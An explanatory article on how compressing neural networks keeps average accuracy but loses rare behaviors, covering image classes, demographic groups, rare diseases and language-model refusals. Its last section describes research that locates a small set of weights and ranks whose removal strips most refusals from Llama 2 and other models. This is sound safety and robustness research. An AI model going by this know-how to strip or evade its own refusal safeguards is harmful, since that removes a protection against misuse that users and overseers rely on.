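# Model components that barely affect average performance but control rare safety behaviors

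## How can a part barely matter on average and still decide a rare case?

Model compression makes a trained neural network smaller, so that it needs less memory and runs faster. Most networks hold more numbers than their tasks require, so engineers can delete or round off a large share of them and lose little average accuracy. To decide which ones, they estimate how much each part contributes, usually as an average over ordinary inputs. A part that matters only rarely gets a low estimate. Such a part might lead a chat model to decline a request for help with fraud, or let an image classifier distinguish two rarely photographed kinds of crab. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) was the first study of what compressed image classifiers lose while their overall accuracy holds.

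### The parts of a network and the ways to shrink it

A network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. A *component* is any part of the network that a researcher can remove or alter by itself. The smallest is a single weight. A neuron is a unit that sums its weighted inputs into one activation. An attention head, found in the transformer networks behind today's language models, carries information from one position in a text to another. Whole layers are also components, and so are directions, which are fixed patterns across many activations. No single weight holds a direction, but a researcher can subtract the pattern wherever it appears. Some large models also contain experts, which are separate sub-networks that a router chooses among for each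 input.

*Ablation* means removing or neutralizing a component to see how the model's behavior changes. For example, in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) set chosen weights to zero and retested the model. The result holds only for the kind of input tested. If a researcher deletes an attention head and sees no change across a thousand encyclopedia paragraphs, they have learned only that the head does little for encyclopedia paragraphs.

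*Pruning* is ablation done to save memory and compute. It sets weights to zero or deletes whole components, and *sparsity* is the share of weights removed. *Quantization* keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so going from sixteen to four rounds each weight much more coarsely. *Distillation* trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of seven compression techniques, describes a common way to combine pruning and distillation, which is to prune a model and then train what is left with the original as its teacher.

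### How a pruning method chooses what to cut

The direct way to measure how much a weight matters is to delete it, run the data again and record the change in *loss*, the error figure that training minimizes. (A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed.) Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) point out in *SNIP* that this takes a separate pass over the data for every weight, which is impractical for a network with millions of them, let alone billions. Pruning methods instead use an *importance score*, which estimates with less computation how much deleting a weight would change the output or the loss.

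The simplest score is the weight's magnitude, its distance from zero:

score = |w|

The smallest weights go first. The rule needs no data at all, and for years it was the default. It does badly on large language models, because the activations that arrive at different weights vary so much in scale. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, explain the problem with a neuron that has two inputs. Say its weights are 0.5 and 2, and the activations that reach them are typically 10 and 1. The smaller weight then contributes 5 to the sum and the larger one only 2, so magnitude pruning cuts the wrong one. Their method, Wanda, multiplies the two quantities:

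score = |w| × ‖x‖₂

Here ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared activations that the weight receives over a sample of text. Wanda ranks each weight only against the others that feed the same output, and deletes the lowest-scoring share of each group. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with Wanda, mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 67.08% to 67.03%. Magnitude pruning lowered it to 60.93%.

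SNIP works from the loss. The gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, so weight times gradient estimates what would happen to the loss if the weight went all the way to zero. In the form that Wei and colleagues apply to trained language models:

score = average over examples of |w × ∂L/∂w|

The score depends on whether you average over examples before or after taking the absolute value. Lee and colleagues, who designed the score for untrained networks, average first. If deleting a weight would add 1 to the loss on one example and subtract 1 on another, their method gives a score of zero, while the later version, which takes absolute values first, gives a score of 1. Even the later version is a local estimate, based on the slope of the loss at the current weights. When a model refuses a request with 99% confidence, that slope is almost zero, and the score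 can miss a steep rise in loss farther away.

Engineers compute scores like Wanda's and SNIP's on a sample of inputs called *calibration data*, which many quantization methods also need. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) describes an objective that pruning and quantization share, which is to choose each layer's compressed weights Ŵ to keep ‖WX − ŴX‖² small, where W is the layer's original weights and X is its input when the model runs on the calibration text. Inputs that never appear in X therefore don't affect the choice of Ŵ.

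### A rare case adds little to a mean

Suppose that deleting part A of a language model raises the loss by 0.02 on every input, while deleting part B raises it by 5 on one input in 1,000 and doesn't change it on the others. The average increase is 0.02 for A but 0.005 (5 ÷ 1,000) for B, so a method that removes the parts with the smallest average effect first will remove B before A.

Because the loss is a logarithm, an increase of 0.02 lowers the probability of the right response by 2%, while an increase of 5 divides it by 148. With an increase of 5, a model that would have refused 99 times in 100 refuses less than once in 100. B would outrank A only if B's case came up more than once in every 250 inputs.

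This arithmetic is correct, and B is the less harmful part to lose if every unit of loss matters equally and requests arrive in the same mix as the test inputs. Neither condition holds for safety. Working instructions for a weapon do more harm than a clumsy sentence with the same loss. People who want such instructions ask for them deliberately and can ask repeatedly, so the test inputs don't reflect how often these requests arrive.

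The example assumes that B has no other job. A part that handled harmful requests and also parsed ordinary sentences would score highly because of the sentences and be kept. Wei and colleagues stress how much a refusal shares with ordinary work, since to decline a request for five steps to commit fraud, a model has to recognize that the user wants steps, identify the crime and phrase an answer. Averages are more likely to hide the importance of the parts behind refusal if those parts do little else, and how far that is true is an empirical question.

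Scores also differ in how much they discount the rare case. Magnitude scores ignore frequency, so B's weights survive if they are large. Wanda squares the activations before adding them up, which gives more weight to occasional large values. An activation of 5 on one token (a word or piece of a word) in 1,000, and zero on the rest, has the same norm as a steady activation of about 0.16, but its mean is only 0.005. Wanda therefore still discounts the rare case, but much less than a plain mean would.

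### Gains and losses cancel

Accuracy can hide a loss even when the affected cases are common. Suppose a model and its compressed version answer the same 1,000 questions. On 60 of them, only the original is right, and on 55, only the compressed version is right. Accuracy falls by just half a percentage point, so the models would seem equivalent to anyone comparing their scores, even though 115 answers (11.5%) have changed between right and wrong.

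Each of those is a *flip*, an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right when the model is compressed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) proposed flips as a measure of how far a compressed model departs from the original. The measure leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. A flip rate still combines all the questions, so it doesn't show whether the 60 losses were spread evenly across subjects or whether 40 of them were on questions about drug interactions.

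*Perplexity*, the other common metric, measures how poorly a language model predicts text on average. It equals e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Opposite errors cancel out here too. If compression halves the probability of one correct token and doubles that of another, perplexity doesn't change. Rare errors also have little effect on it. If removing part B added 0.005 to the average loss per token, perplexity would rise by about half a percent.

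Refusals need to be counted separately because refusal is "a behavior, not a likelihood" (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*). The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The share that it answers is the *harmful compliance rate*, which many papers call the attack success rate. *Over-refusal* means declining harmless requests, often because they contain alarming words, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process. A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so that figure means little without an over-refusal figure beside it. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that compression can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to refuse.

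The refusal rate nets gains against losses just as accuracy does. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues count in one direction only. Their *conditional flip rate* is the share of the original model's refusals that become compliance after compression:

conditional flip rate = (requests that the original refuses and the compressed model answers) ÷ (requests that the original refuses)

Suppose the original model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests. The compressed model refuses 76 of those 90, plus 4 of the 10 that the original answered. The refusal rate drops from 90% to 80%, but the compressed model no longer refuses 14 of the 90 requests that the original refused, a conditional flip rate of 15.6%.

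### What calibration sets contain

The data included the one input in 1,000 where part B matters. Without that input, part B would have scored zero under any formula, whatever it did on inputs outside the data. A part's score therefore depends on which inputs engineers put in the calibration set.

The average is usually taken over a small amount of generic text. Williams and Aletras found that developers commonly used 128 samples of 2,048 tokens each, picked at random from web pages or from a model's pre-training data. Two years later, *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) still gave 128 samples of C4, a large cleaned scrape of the web, as the default for pruning language models. That is plenty for estimating an average, and Wanda works with as few as eight samples, but catching a rare case takes far more. If a case turns up in one sample in 1,000, a random set of 128 misses it 88% of the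 time, and a set of 512 still misses it 60% of the time.

C4 also contains less of some kinds of text than a random sample of the web would. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that C4's makers started with a web snapshot from April 2019 and removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. In a sample of the removed pages, only about a third fell into largely sexual clusters; others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The filter removed 42% of the documents that a dialect model classed as African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of what remained. If 128 calibration samples are random documents from C4, about nine times in ten they include no African American English. They are also unlikely to include an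 AI assistant declining a harmful request, because the text was scraped in 2019.

Current tools lean more toward conversation. vLLM's *Choosing your dataset*, the guide to a widely used compression tool, suggests 128 to 512 samples and lists four popular sources: UltraChat (conversations), Open-Platypus (instructions with answers), WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and C4. NVIDIA's tool by default combines CNN and Daily Mail news articles with a set of post-training examples, and its sample count recently doubled to 1,024. Neither tool's list includes a dataset built from harmful requests, though the chat data may well contain an occasional refusal. The vLLM guide does advise developers to match the data to the intended use, and they can supply their own.

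*Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025) observes that developers have generally assumed the composition of the calibration set matters little. That assumption is nearly right for average accuracy under mild compression. In *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (Jiang, Chen and Tian, 2026), changing the calibration text moved mean accuracy by less than a tenth of a point with each of the four main methods tested at four bits.

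The choice of calibration text can matter more under harsher compression. Williams and Aletras pruned half the weights of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA using ten different random samples of C4, and accuracy on one language-inference test ranged from 52.7% to 61.7%, though some of that spread is noise because the test is small. When quantizing models to two bits, Jiang and colleagues added training documents from a few question-answering tasks to the generic calibration text. With the method that responded most, accuracy rose by 3.86 points on the three tasks they targeted and by 0.20 points on five tasks whose documents they left out. They had targeted those three because quantization greatly reduced accuracy on them, so there may also have been more accuracy to regain. About 90% of the mean gain remained when the added documents marked wrong answers as correct. Calibration text therefore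 most likely helps by producing the relevant activations in the network, whether or not it contains the right answers.

None of those tasks involves refusing a request. *Q-resafe* (2025) tested safety and found that it declined after quantization, even with benign calibration sets. The paper attributes the decline to an objective that preserves general usefulness but neglects safety.

Developers can also miss the rare case when they test the finished model. Sun and colleagues judged Wanda by perplexity on Wikipedia text and by those seven tasks, none of which contains a harmful request. The choice of test matters a lot even for ordinary abilities. When von Rad and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the model kept 84% of its original score on knowledge questions but only 40% on multi-step reasoning. Across the techniques they compared, models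 that kept their performance did not necessarily keep their safety, fairness or privacy.

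## Which classes and groups does a compressed image classifier lose?

Image classifiers are a good place to look for hidden losses because every test image has a label, so researchers can score each class separately. Hooker and colleagues did this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on two other datasets. They trained 30 networks for each setting because networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights disagree about some images even without compression. Comparing only one original network with one compressed network would confuse these chance differences with the effect of compression. Their pruning method gradually removed the smallest weights during training and allowed removed weights to return later in training.

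### How many classes shift

For each network and each class, they subtracted overall accuracy from accuracy on that class. This gave 30 figures per class for the uncompressed networks and 30 for each compression setting. They compared the two sets with a Welch t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than the scatter in the measurements would explain. They counted a class as affected if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large no more than 5% of the time.

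A test at that level flags about 50 of 1,000 classes even if compression affects none of them. If m classes really shifted and the test detected all of them, it would flag about m + 0.05 × (1,000 − m). Setting this equal to the number of classes flagged and solving for m gives the rough estimates in the fourth column below, which would be higher if the test missed some real shifts.

| ImageNet networks | Accuracy | Classes flagged | Flagged beyond chance (estimate) | Images with a new majority label |
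|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | – | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 19 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 126 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 339 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 618 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 8 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 99 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 73 | 2,093 |

The counts for 16-bit storage and 30% pruning are close to what chance would give. The count for 90% pruning is far above chance, but those networks also lost four points of accuracy, which any developer would notice. The 50% pruning result is better evidence that a steady average can hide changes in individual classes, because accuracy fell by only 0.8 points while well over 100 classes shifted relative to the average. Eight-bit quantization shifted fewer classes than heavy pruning did. On CIFAR-10, which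 has ten classes, the test never flagged more than two.

The test flags classes that gained accuracy relative to the average as well as classes that lost it, and with 30 networks on each side it can detect quite small shifts. Hooker and colleagues report, however, that the average drop among the affected classes was far larger than the average gain.

### The images whose label changes

For each image, they also compared the label that the 30 uncompressed networks chose most often with the label that the 30 compressed networks chose most often. If the two differ, the image is a *pruning identified exemplar*. At 90% sparsity, 10.27% of ImageNet's test images met this definition.

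Some of these label changes are noise. Storing the weights in 16 bits rounds them so slightly that accuracy hardly changes, yet it changed the majority label on 2,019 images, more than pruning 30% of the weights did. Most likely, about 2,000 images are close calls on which any two batches of 30 networks would disagree. If so, pruning accounts for roughly 3,000 of the 5,136 changes at 90% sparsity.

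Uncompressed networks classified 39.81% of those 5,136 images correctly, compared with 76.75% of the whole test set. This gap follows partly from the definition, which tends to select images that were already hard to classify. An image's majority label can easily change when the 30 networks split 16 to 14, but almost never when 29 of them agree.

To find out what these images had in common, Hooker and colleagues showed 85 volunteers 1,230 images, some affected and some not, without revealing which was which. The volunteers judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20.05% of the affected images, compared with 8.90% of the others. They found several objects, and so several defensible labels, in 59.15% of the affected images and 39.53% of the others. A changed answer may therefore not be a loss in more than half of the affected images. The difference was widest for images that called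 for a fine distinction, such as rock crab or fiddler crab. These made up 43.55% of the affected images and 8.9% of the others, and on them the compressed networks may really have lost an ability.

Pruning also reduced accuracy more on damaged photographs, which were not in the training data, than on clean ones. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by about 5% of its original value on clean images and by 40%, from 42.23% to 25.29%, on images with random black and white specks.

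ImageNet's classes are broadly similar in size, so these results are more about hard or unusual images than small classes. Researchers used photographs of people to study how compression affects small groups.

### Hair color in CelebA

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, to decide whether a person is blond. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%, but it raised the false positive rate (the share of non-blond people labeled blond) by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women.

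Those are relative increases from small starting values. In absolute terms, the false positive rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4% for men and from 4.12% to about 4.4% for women. That rate covers only people who aren't blond, so it doesn't directly measure how pruning affects blond men. The false negative rate, which is the share of blond people the network misses, rose from 62.65% to about 68% for men and from 19.09% to about 27% for women. The uncompressed network already missed most blond men, but pruning raised the false negative rate more for women, in both absolute and relative terms. So the evidence here that compression disproportionately harms the rarest group is weaker than it seems from the headline number.

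Both papers also count the CelebA images whose majority label changes, and these counts can't be right. At 99% sparsity they report 8,754 such images, about 44% of the test set. There are only two labels, so most networks must be wrong on each of those images either before or after pruning. Given average error rates of 5.3% and 9.0%, that is possible for at most 29% of the images.

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, got a more reassuring result on the same portraits. They trained each network for longer and on all 40 of CelebA's attributes at once. They also removed the smallest weights across the whole network, whereas the earlier work had pruned layer by layer. Accuracy rose from 90.4% to 91.3% at 95% sparsity, and bias did not increase significantly until sparsity reached 90% to 95%.

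Their main measure was bias amplification. If women are 80% of the people wearing earrings in the test images but 85% of the people the network labels as wearing them, the amplification is 0.05. This differs from a group's error rate, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. When Iofinova and colleagues trained networks on one attribute at a time, as the hair color study had, sparsity made little difference to amplification. But amplification was about as high in an unpruned network trained this way as in a jointly trained one with 99.5% of its weights removed, so the training method mattered at least as much as pruning.

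They also found that jointly trained networks give the less common answer too rarely, and that pruning makes this worse. Unpruned networks gave it 90% as often as it was true, which fell to 81% at 99.5% sparsity. Resetting the cutoff for each attribute, without using information about gender or age, almost eliminated bias amplification at sparsities up to 90%. At least some of the apparent loss of ability may therefore come from a misplaced cutoff.

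### Why a small group can lose more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, tried to explain mathematically why pruning hurts some groups more than others. Let θ be the trained weights, θ′ the weights after pruning (with zeros where pruning removed something), and Δ = θ′ − θ. The extra loss of group a is the rise in its average loss L_a:

R(a) = L_a(θ′) − L_a(θ)

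A Taylor expansion estimates this rise from the slope and curvature of the loss at θ:

R(a) = g_a · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H_a Δ + terms of order ‖Δ‖³

The gradient g_a lists the slopes for all the weights, and its norm ‖g_a‖ is the length of that list as a vector. The Hessian H_a is a table of second derivatives, which record how fast those slopes themselves change. Its largest eigenvalue, λ_a, is the curvature in the direction in which the loss bends upward most sharply. The product g_a · Δ can't exceed the product of the two lengths, and the curvature along Δ can't exceed λ_a, so:

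R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ ‖Δ‖ + ½ λ_a ‖Δ‖² + terms of order ‖Δ‖³

Pruning changes the weights by the same Δ for every group, so apart from the last terms, the groups' bounds differ only in the gradient norm and the largest eigenvalue.

Now suppose there are two groups, with n_a and n_b training examples. Training stops at a minimum, where the gradient of the overall loss is zero:

n_a g_a + n_b g_b = 0, so g_a = −(n_b / n_a) g_b

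If group a has 900 examples and group b has 100, group b's average gradient after training is nine times as long as group a's and points the opposite way. Changing the weights could still reduce group b's loss a lot, but would barely improve group a's.

The opposite directions also explain how the average loss can stay the same while one group's loss rises. If the slope term adds 0.09 to the loss of the group of 100, it must subtract 0.01 from the loss of the group of 900, which leaves the mean unchanged. But the small group's loss could equally fall by 0.09 while the large group's rises by 0.01. The upper bound limits how much a group can lose, but doesn't show that it will lose anything. It is also least informative under heavy pruning, where Δ is large and the neglected third-order terms may dominate.

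Tran and colleagues state the result about gradients for any two groups in a dataset, but their proof leaves out all other groups, and the result can fail when there are three. Suppose a model has a single weight w and three groups of 50, 30 and 20 people, whose losses are ½(w + 3)², ½(w − 5)² and ½w². The average loss is lowest at w = 0, where the gradients are 3, −5 and 0, so the smallest group has no gradient. *Disparate Impact on Group Accuracy of Linearization for Private Inference* (2024), which applies the argument to another way of simplifying networks, repeats the two-group proof. The result does hold in general when one group is compared with everyone else pooled together.

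The pattern can still be common in practice. Tran and colleagues tested it with nine age groups by repeating the training images of each of three groups up to 20 times. Once a group was large enough, its gradient norm fell below those of the other eight.

Both terms in the bound also depend on how well the network has learned a group. The gradient grows with the network's errors on that group. The largest eigenvalue tends to grow with those errors too, and with the number of examples near the decision boundary, where predictions are uncertain. For a two-way classifier that gives probability p to one answer, the boundary effect is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Compression could therefore harm a large group that the network has learned poorly more than a small group that it has learned well.

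### Faces, and a training penalty

Tran and colleagues ran their main experiments on UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 face photographs, using a network that sorts faces into five ethnic categories. White faces make up 42% of the images, and the category "Others" makes up 7%. The unpruned network was accurate on White faces and much less accurate on Others. As they removed more weights, accuracy on White faces held steady and eventually rose, while accuracy on Others dropped sharply.

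This fits the theory, but part of it has a simpler explanation. The groups are also the answers the network chooses from, so a damaged network that falls back on the most common answer will score better on White faces. One that always answered "White" would get every White face right and all the others wrong. The pruned CelebA networks show a similar drift, giving the less common answer less and less often.

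As a remedy, Tran and colleagues changed the training objective. Ideally it would keep every group's gradient norm and largest eigenvalue equal to those of the whole dataset, but computing these at each step takes more than ten times as long. They settled for requiring each group's loss to equal the overall loss:

minimize L(θ) subject to L_a(θ) = L(θ) for every group a

The training procedure turns each of these conditions into a penalty and raises the penalty's weight while the condition remains unmet. The experiments used a small network that classified ethnicity, with age groups as the groups to protect, and measured unfairness as the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups. At 90% sparsity, applying the penalty to the pruned network cut the gap from 13.4 points to 5, but overall accuracy fell sharply, from 55.9% to 47.2%. At 50% sparsity, applying it both before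 and after pruning narrowed the gap from 18.6 points to 14.4 and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. At 70%, applying it only after pruning made the gap slightly wider.

Without any penalty, the gap in this experiment was 17.9 points at 30% sparsity and 13.4 points at 90%, so it was smaller with heavier pruning, contrary to the paper's general claim. This was also the experiment in which the groups were not the classes the model had to predict.

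Equalizing the losses across groups also tries to correct any unfairness in the original network. *Balancing Act* (2023) separates that unfairness from the unfairness that pruning adds. It measures how much accuracy each group loses to pruning, subtracts the accuracy drop over the whole dataset, and limits the difference for every group. If the original network was already less accurate for one group and pruning lowered every group's accuracy by one point, the difference would be zero for every group, and pruning would count as having no disparate impact.

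### Rare diseases

Medical images are a harder test because some diseases are hundreds of times rarer than others. Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, trained 30 networks on each of two chest X-ray collections and deleted the smallest weights without retraining. Mean performance didn't fall significantly until they had removed 60% to 65% of the weights. The rarer a disease was in the training data, the less pruning it generally took to lower the network's score on that disease by a fifth. The rank correlation between a disease's frequency and the amount of pruning needed to cause that drop was 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other, where 1 would be a perfect match.

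As the classifier was compressed, its scores also fell in similar ways for diseases that often occur in the same patient. Emphysema is far more common than pneumomediastinum (air in the middle of the chest), but the two often occur together, and their scores fell much more similarly than their frequencies alone would predict.

Holste and colleagues also picked out the 5% of test images on which the unpruned and heavily pruned networks disagreed most. The five rarest diseases were 3 to 15 times as common in these images as in the rest. Six radiologists reviewed 120 of these X-rays and 120 others. They fully agreed with the label on 55% of the first group and 57.5% of the second, which was not a statistically significant difference. Bad labels therefore don't explain the networks' disagreement here, although they partly do on ImageNet.

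In September 2026, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues published a larger study of whether this "long-tail forgetting" depends on the pruning method, *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*. They used a set of skin-lesion photographs and one of the same X-ray collections, whose training data contain 44,625 images with no finding and only 88 with pneumomediastinum. They pruned two network designs to sparsities of up to 95% by weight size, at random, with SNIP and with GraSP, which is designed to keep gradients flowing through the network. Performance on rarer classes generally declined earlier and further under all four methods.

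SNIP preserved performance best overall, but the comparison isn't fair. For SNIP and GraSP, Khalid and colleagues chose which weights to prune before training on the medical images, then trained the pruned networks. They applied the other two methods to trained networks and did not retrain them after pruning. Much of SNIP's advantage may come from that difference in training. They also ran each setting only three times.

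Both studies measure the damage in a way that makes rare diseases look more fragile than they are. They use average precision, which scores how well a network ranks images with a given label above images without it. Random ranking gets a score equal to the label's share of the images, which in Khalid and colleagues' X-ray test set is 0.38 for "no finding" and 0.003 for the rarest label. If a network scored 0.6 on both labels and pruning reduced it to random ranking, its score would fall by 37% on the common label and by more than 99% on the rare one, although it had lost all its ability on both. If both scores instead fell by one fifth, to 0.48, the network would lose more than half of its advantage over random ranking on the common label but only a fifth on the rare one.

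Pruning by weight size seems to bring networks close to that state at 95% sparsity. Khalid and colleagues measured how strongly the predicted class score responds to the network's internal image features. After this pruning, the response was close to zero in at least 99% of measurements, compared with 28% to 66% in the unpruned networks. Correlations at this sparsity are therefore weak evidence of which diseases a usable network would lose. The SNIP results are more informative because those networks still worked but did worse on the rarer classes.

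Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network trains on so many examples of common diseases that it learns several overlapping ways to recognize them, while recognizing a rare disease depends on a few pathways that pruning can easily remove. Those pathways would correspond to part B in the earlier example, but the researchers did not trace them to test this explanation.

### Does every way of compressing a network do this?

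Quantization can produce a similar pattern on a smaller scale. *CropCop* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a 120-class plant-health classifier fell from 98.509% to 98.460% after quantization. Classes with fewer than 200 training images lost an average of 2.5 to 3 points in F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, while better-represented classes hardly changed. Several classes had only 7 to 30 test images, though, so one or two mistakes could move their scores by several points. *FairQuant* (2026) notes that giving every weight the same small number of bits can hurt the worst-served group in skin-lesion classification, and proposes giving more bits to the weights that matter most across skin-tone groups.

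The damage can also come from an avoidable choice in the pruning recipe. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studies small networks that detect attacks on connected devices from tables of data. Pruning these networks layer by layer makes them much worse at detecting some classes of attack, but a different recipe avoids most of that damage. The paper doesn't extend this conclusion to large image networks, where the first layer has thousands of weights and standard tools often leave it unpruned. It does show that uneven damage alone doesn't prove that a network lacks the capacity for its rare classes.

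Other ways of saving computation have had mixed effects. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) tested methods that discard half of the image patches a model processes without changing its weights. Averaged over eight datasets, five of six standard methods changed accuracy on the worst-served group by no more than about 7% of its original value, and two of the five improved it slightly. The sixth, which uses a text prompt to help choose patches, lowered it by 36.7%. In speech recognition, *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) found that the first round of pruning reduced the average error rate while the worst-served ethnic group's error rate rose.

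None of these comparisons identifies the weights responsible. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) does so for a vision transformer, an image classifier built on the same design as today's language models. Before pruning, the researchers traced a circuit for each class, the part of the network that produces the decision for that class. In this network, the circuits identified in advance the weights through which pruning harmed each class.

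## Do language models have parts that serve refusal and little else?

A language model's counterpart to those class circuits would be a *safety region*, a set of components that controls refusals and contributes little to other abilities. An importance score averaged over ordinary text would rank such components low, as it did part B in the earlier example. Wei and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to find a safety region, studying the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2.

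### Subtracting what ordinary answers need

Because refusing a request also takes ordinary language skills, Wei and colleagues scored each weight twice with SNIP. One score came from harmful requests paired with refusals that the 7B model had written. The other came from ordinary instructions and their answers, with safety-related examples filtered out. They then took the weights with the highest refusal scores and struck out any that also scored high on ordinary instructions:

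isolated weights = {top weights for refusals} − {top weights for ordinary instructions}

If the refusal list contains weights 1 to 5 and the ordinary list contains weights 3 to 9, the isolated weights are 1 and 2. The paper calls them neurons, but they are single weights. An isolated weight only has to score below a cutoff on ordinary instructions. It can still be of some use there, so removing many may reduce some of the model's abilities.

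They also looked for refusals in *ranks*. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces that each write their output along a single direction. Each piece is a rank, and the matrices they studied in the 7B model have 4,096 ranks each. Let Π_s be the projection that keeps only the output directions most important during refusals, and let Π_u do the same for ordinary instructions. The part they removed from a matrix W is:

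ΔW = (I − Π_u) Π_s W

Here I is the identity, which changes nothing, so I − Π_u removes whatever lies along the directions needed for ordinary instructions. If ordinary answers depended on the east–west axis and refusals pointed northeast, the method would delete only the northward part.

### What removal did to Llama 2

Wei and colleagues measured harmful compliance on 100 harmful requests and defined ability as the mean accuracy on six multiple-choice and yes/no tasks. Three tasks offer two answers and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. The last column below uses that figure to estimate how much of the model's accuracy above guessing remained.

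| Removed from the 7B model | Harmful compliance | Mean accuracy | Accuracy above guessing that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.58 | 100% |
| Isolated weights, under 1% of the total | 6–21% | 0.54–0.58 | 80–100% |
| Isolated weights, 2–3% of the total | 70–92% | 0.51–0.53 | 66–76% |
| Isolated ranks, up to about 2.5% of the total | 65–71% | 0.57–0.59 | 95% or more |

The rank results fit the idea of a safety region well because most refusals disappeared while accuracy barely changed. Removing 2–3% of the weights eliminated more refusals but also reduced accuracy above chance by a quarter to a third. Removing less than 1% left most refusals in place under normal use, but harmful compliance reached at least 84% when an attacker also manipulated the prompt or the way the model samples its answers.

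Refusal was harder to separate from general ability in the 13B model. In the cases where rank removal left its accuracy at 0.60 or higher, the model still refused most harmful requests, complying with 30% to 41% of them. In the one reported case where it complied with 91%, its accuracy was only 0.52. All these figures are the best results from a search over many cutoffs, so a typical cutoff would separate refusal from ability less well. The next section covers later tests of whether the region stays the same when the prompts change.

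In a control experiment, Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest refusal scores without first excluding those needed for ordinary instructions. Accuracy fell to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. Removing only the single most important rank for refusals lowered it to 0.38. So refusals depend mostly on parts of the model that also serve other tasks, and the isolated weights are what remains after excluding those parts.

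The control also exposes a weakness in the paper's measure of safety. It counted any response without the usual refusal phrases as harmful compliance, so a model that produced gibberish would count as fully compliant. Gibberish may explain the complete loss of safety that the paper reports in the control. The models without the isolated weights could still answer test questions, so they were probably coherent, but the lack of refusal phrases doesn't prove that their responses contained usable instructions.

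The control is partly reassuring for compression, because pruning will tend to keep the parts that serve both refusal and general performance. It has no such tendency to keep the parts that serve refusal and little else, and removing those was enough to end most refusals.

The scores can also help strengthen a model. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights least important for refusals, the 7B model became slightly more resistant to attacks that manipulate sampling. So did the 13B model when they used SNIP scores, but it became less resistant when they used Wanda scores. Pruning therefore doesn't have to weaken refusals if the score takes them into account.

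### Does it help to protect the region?

If a model's refusals depend on a few weights, freezing those weights during later training should preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights most important for safety while they fine-tuned the 7B model on small sets of harmless instructions. Even harmless data like these are known to erode refusals.

Freezing weights made much difference only with the smallest training set, where it cut harmful compliance from 53% to 23%. With the largest set, harmful compliance rose to 94% with no weights frozen and to 89% with 67% of the model's weights frozen. The frozen share was far larger than the 3% in the removal experiment, so protecting too few weights can't explain the failure.

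The removal experiment shows that refusals depend on the isolated weights when the rest of the network is unchanged. The freezing experiment shows that keeping important weights fixed is not enough to preserve refusals once the rest changes. A frozen weight still receives its input from other parts of the network, and Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. Compressing a model by rounding all the weights outside a safety region might cause a similar problem, although rounding errors, unlike training, don't consistently make a model more compliant.

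*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result on two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The researchers used optimization to search for a whole circuit of attention heads and neurons, whereas Wei and colleagues had scored weights one by one. The reported circuit contains 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing it raised harmful compliance from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept 92.1% of its general ability. When the researchers trained a model to be more helpful but left the circuit unchanged, the model kept 96.5% of its safety.

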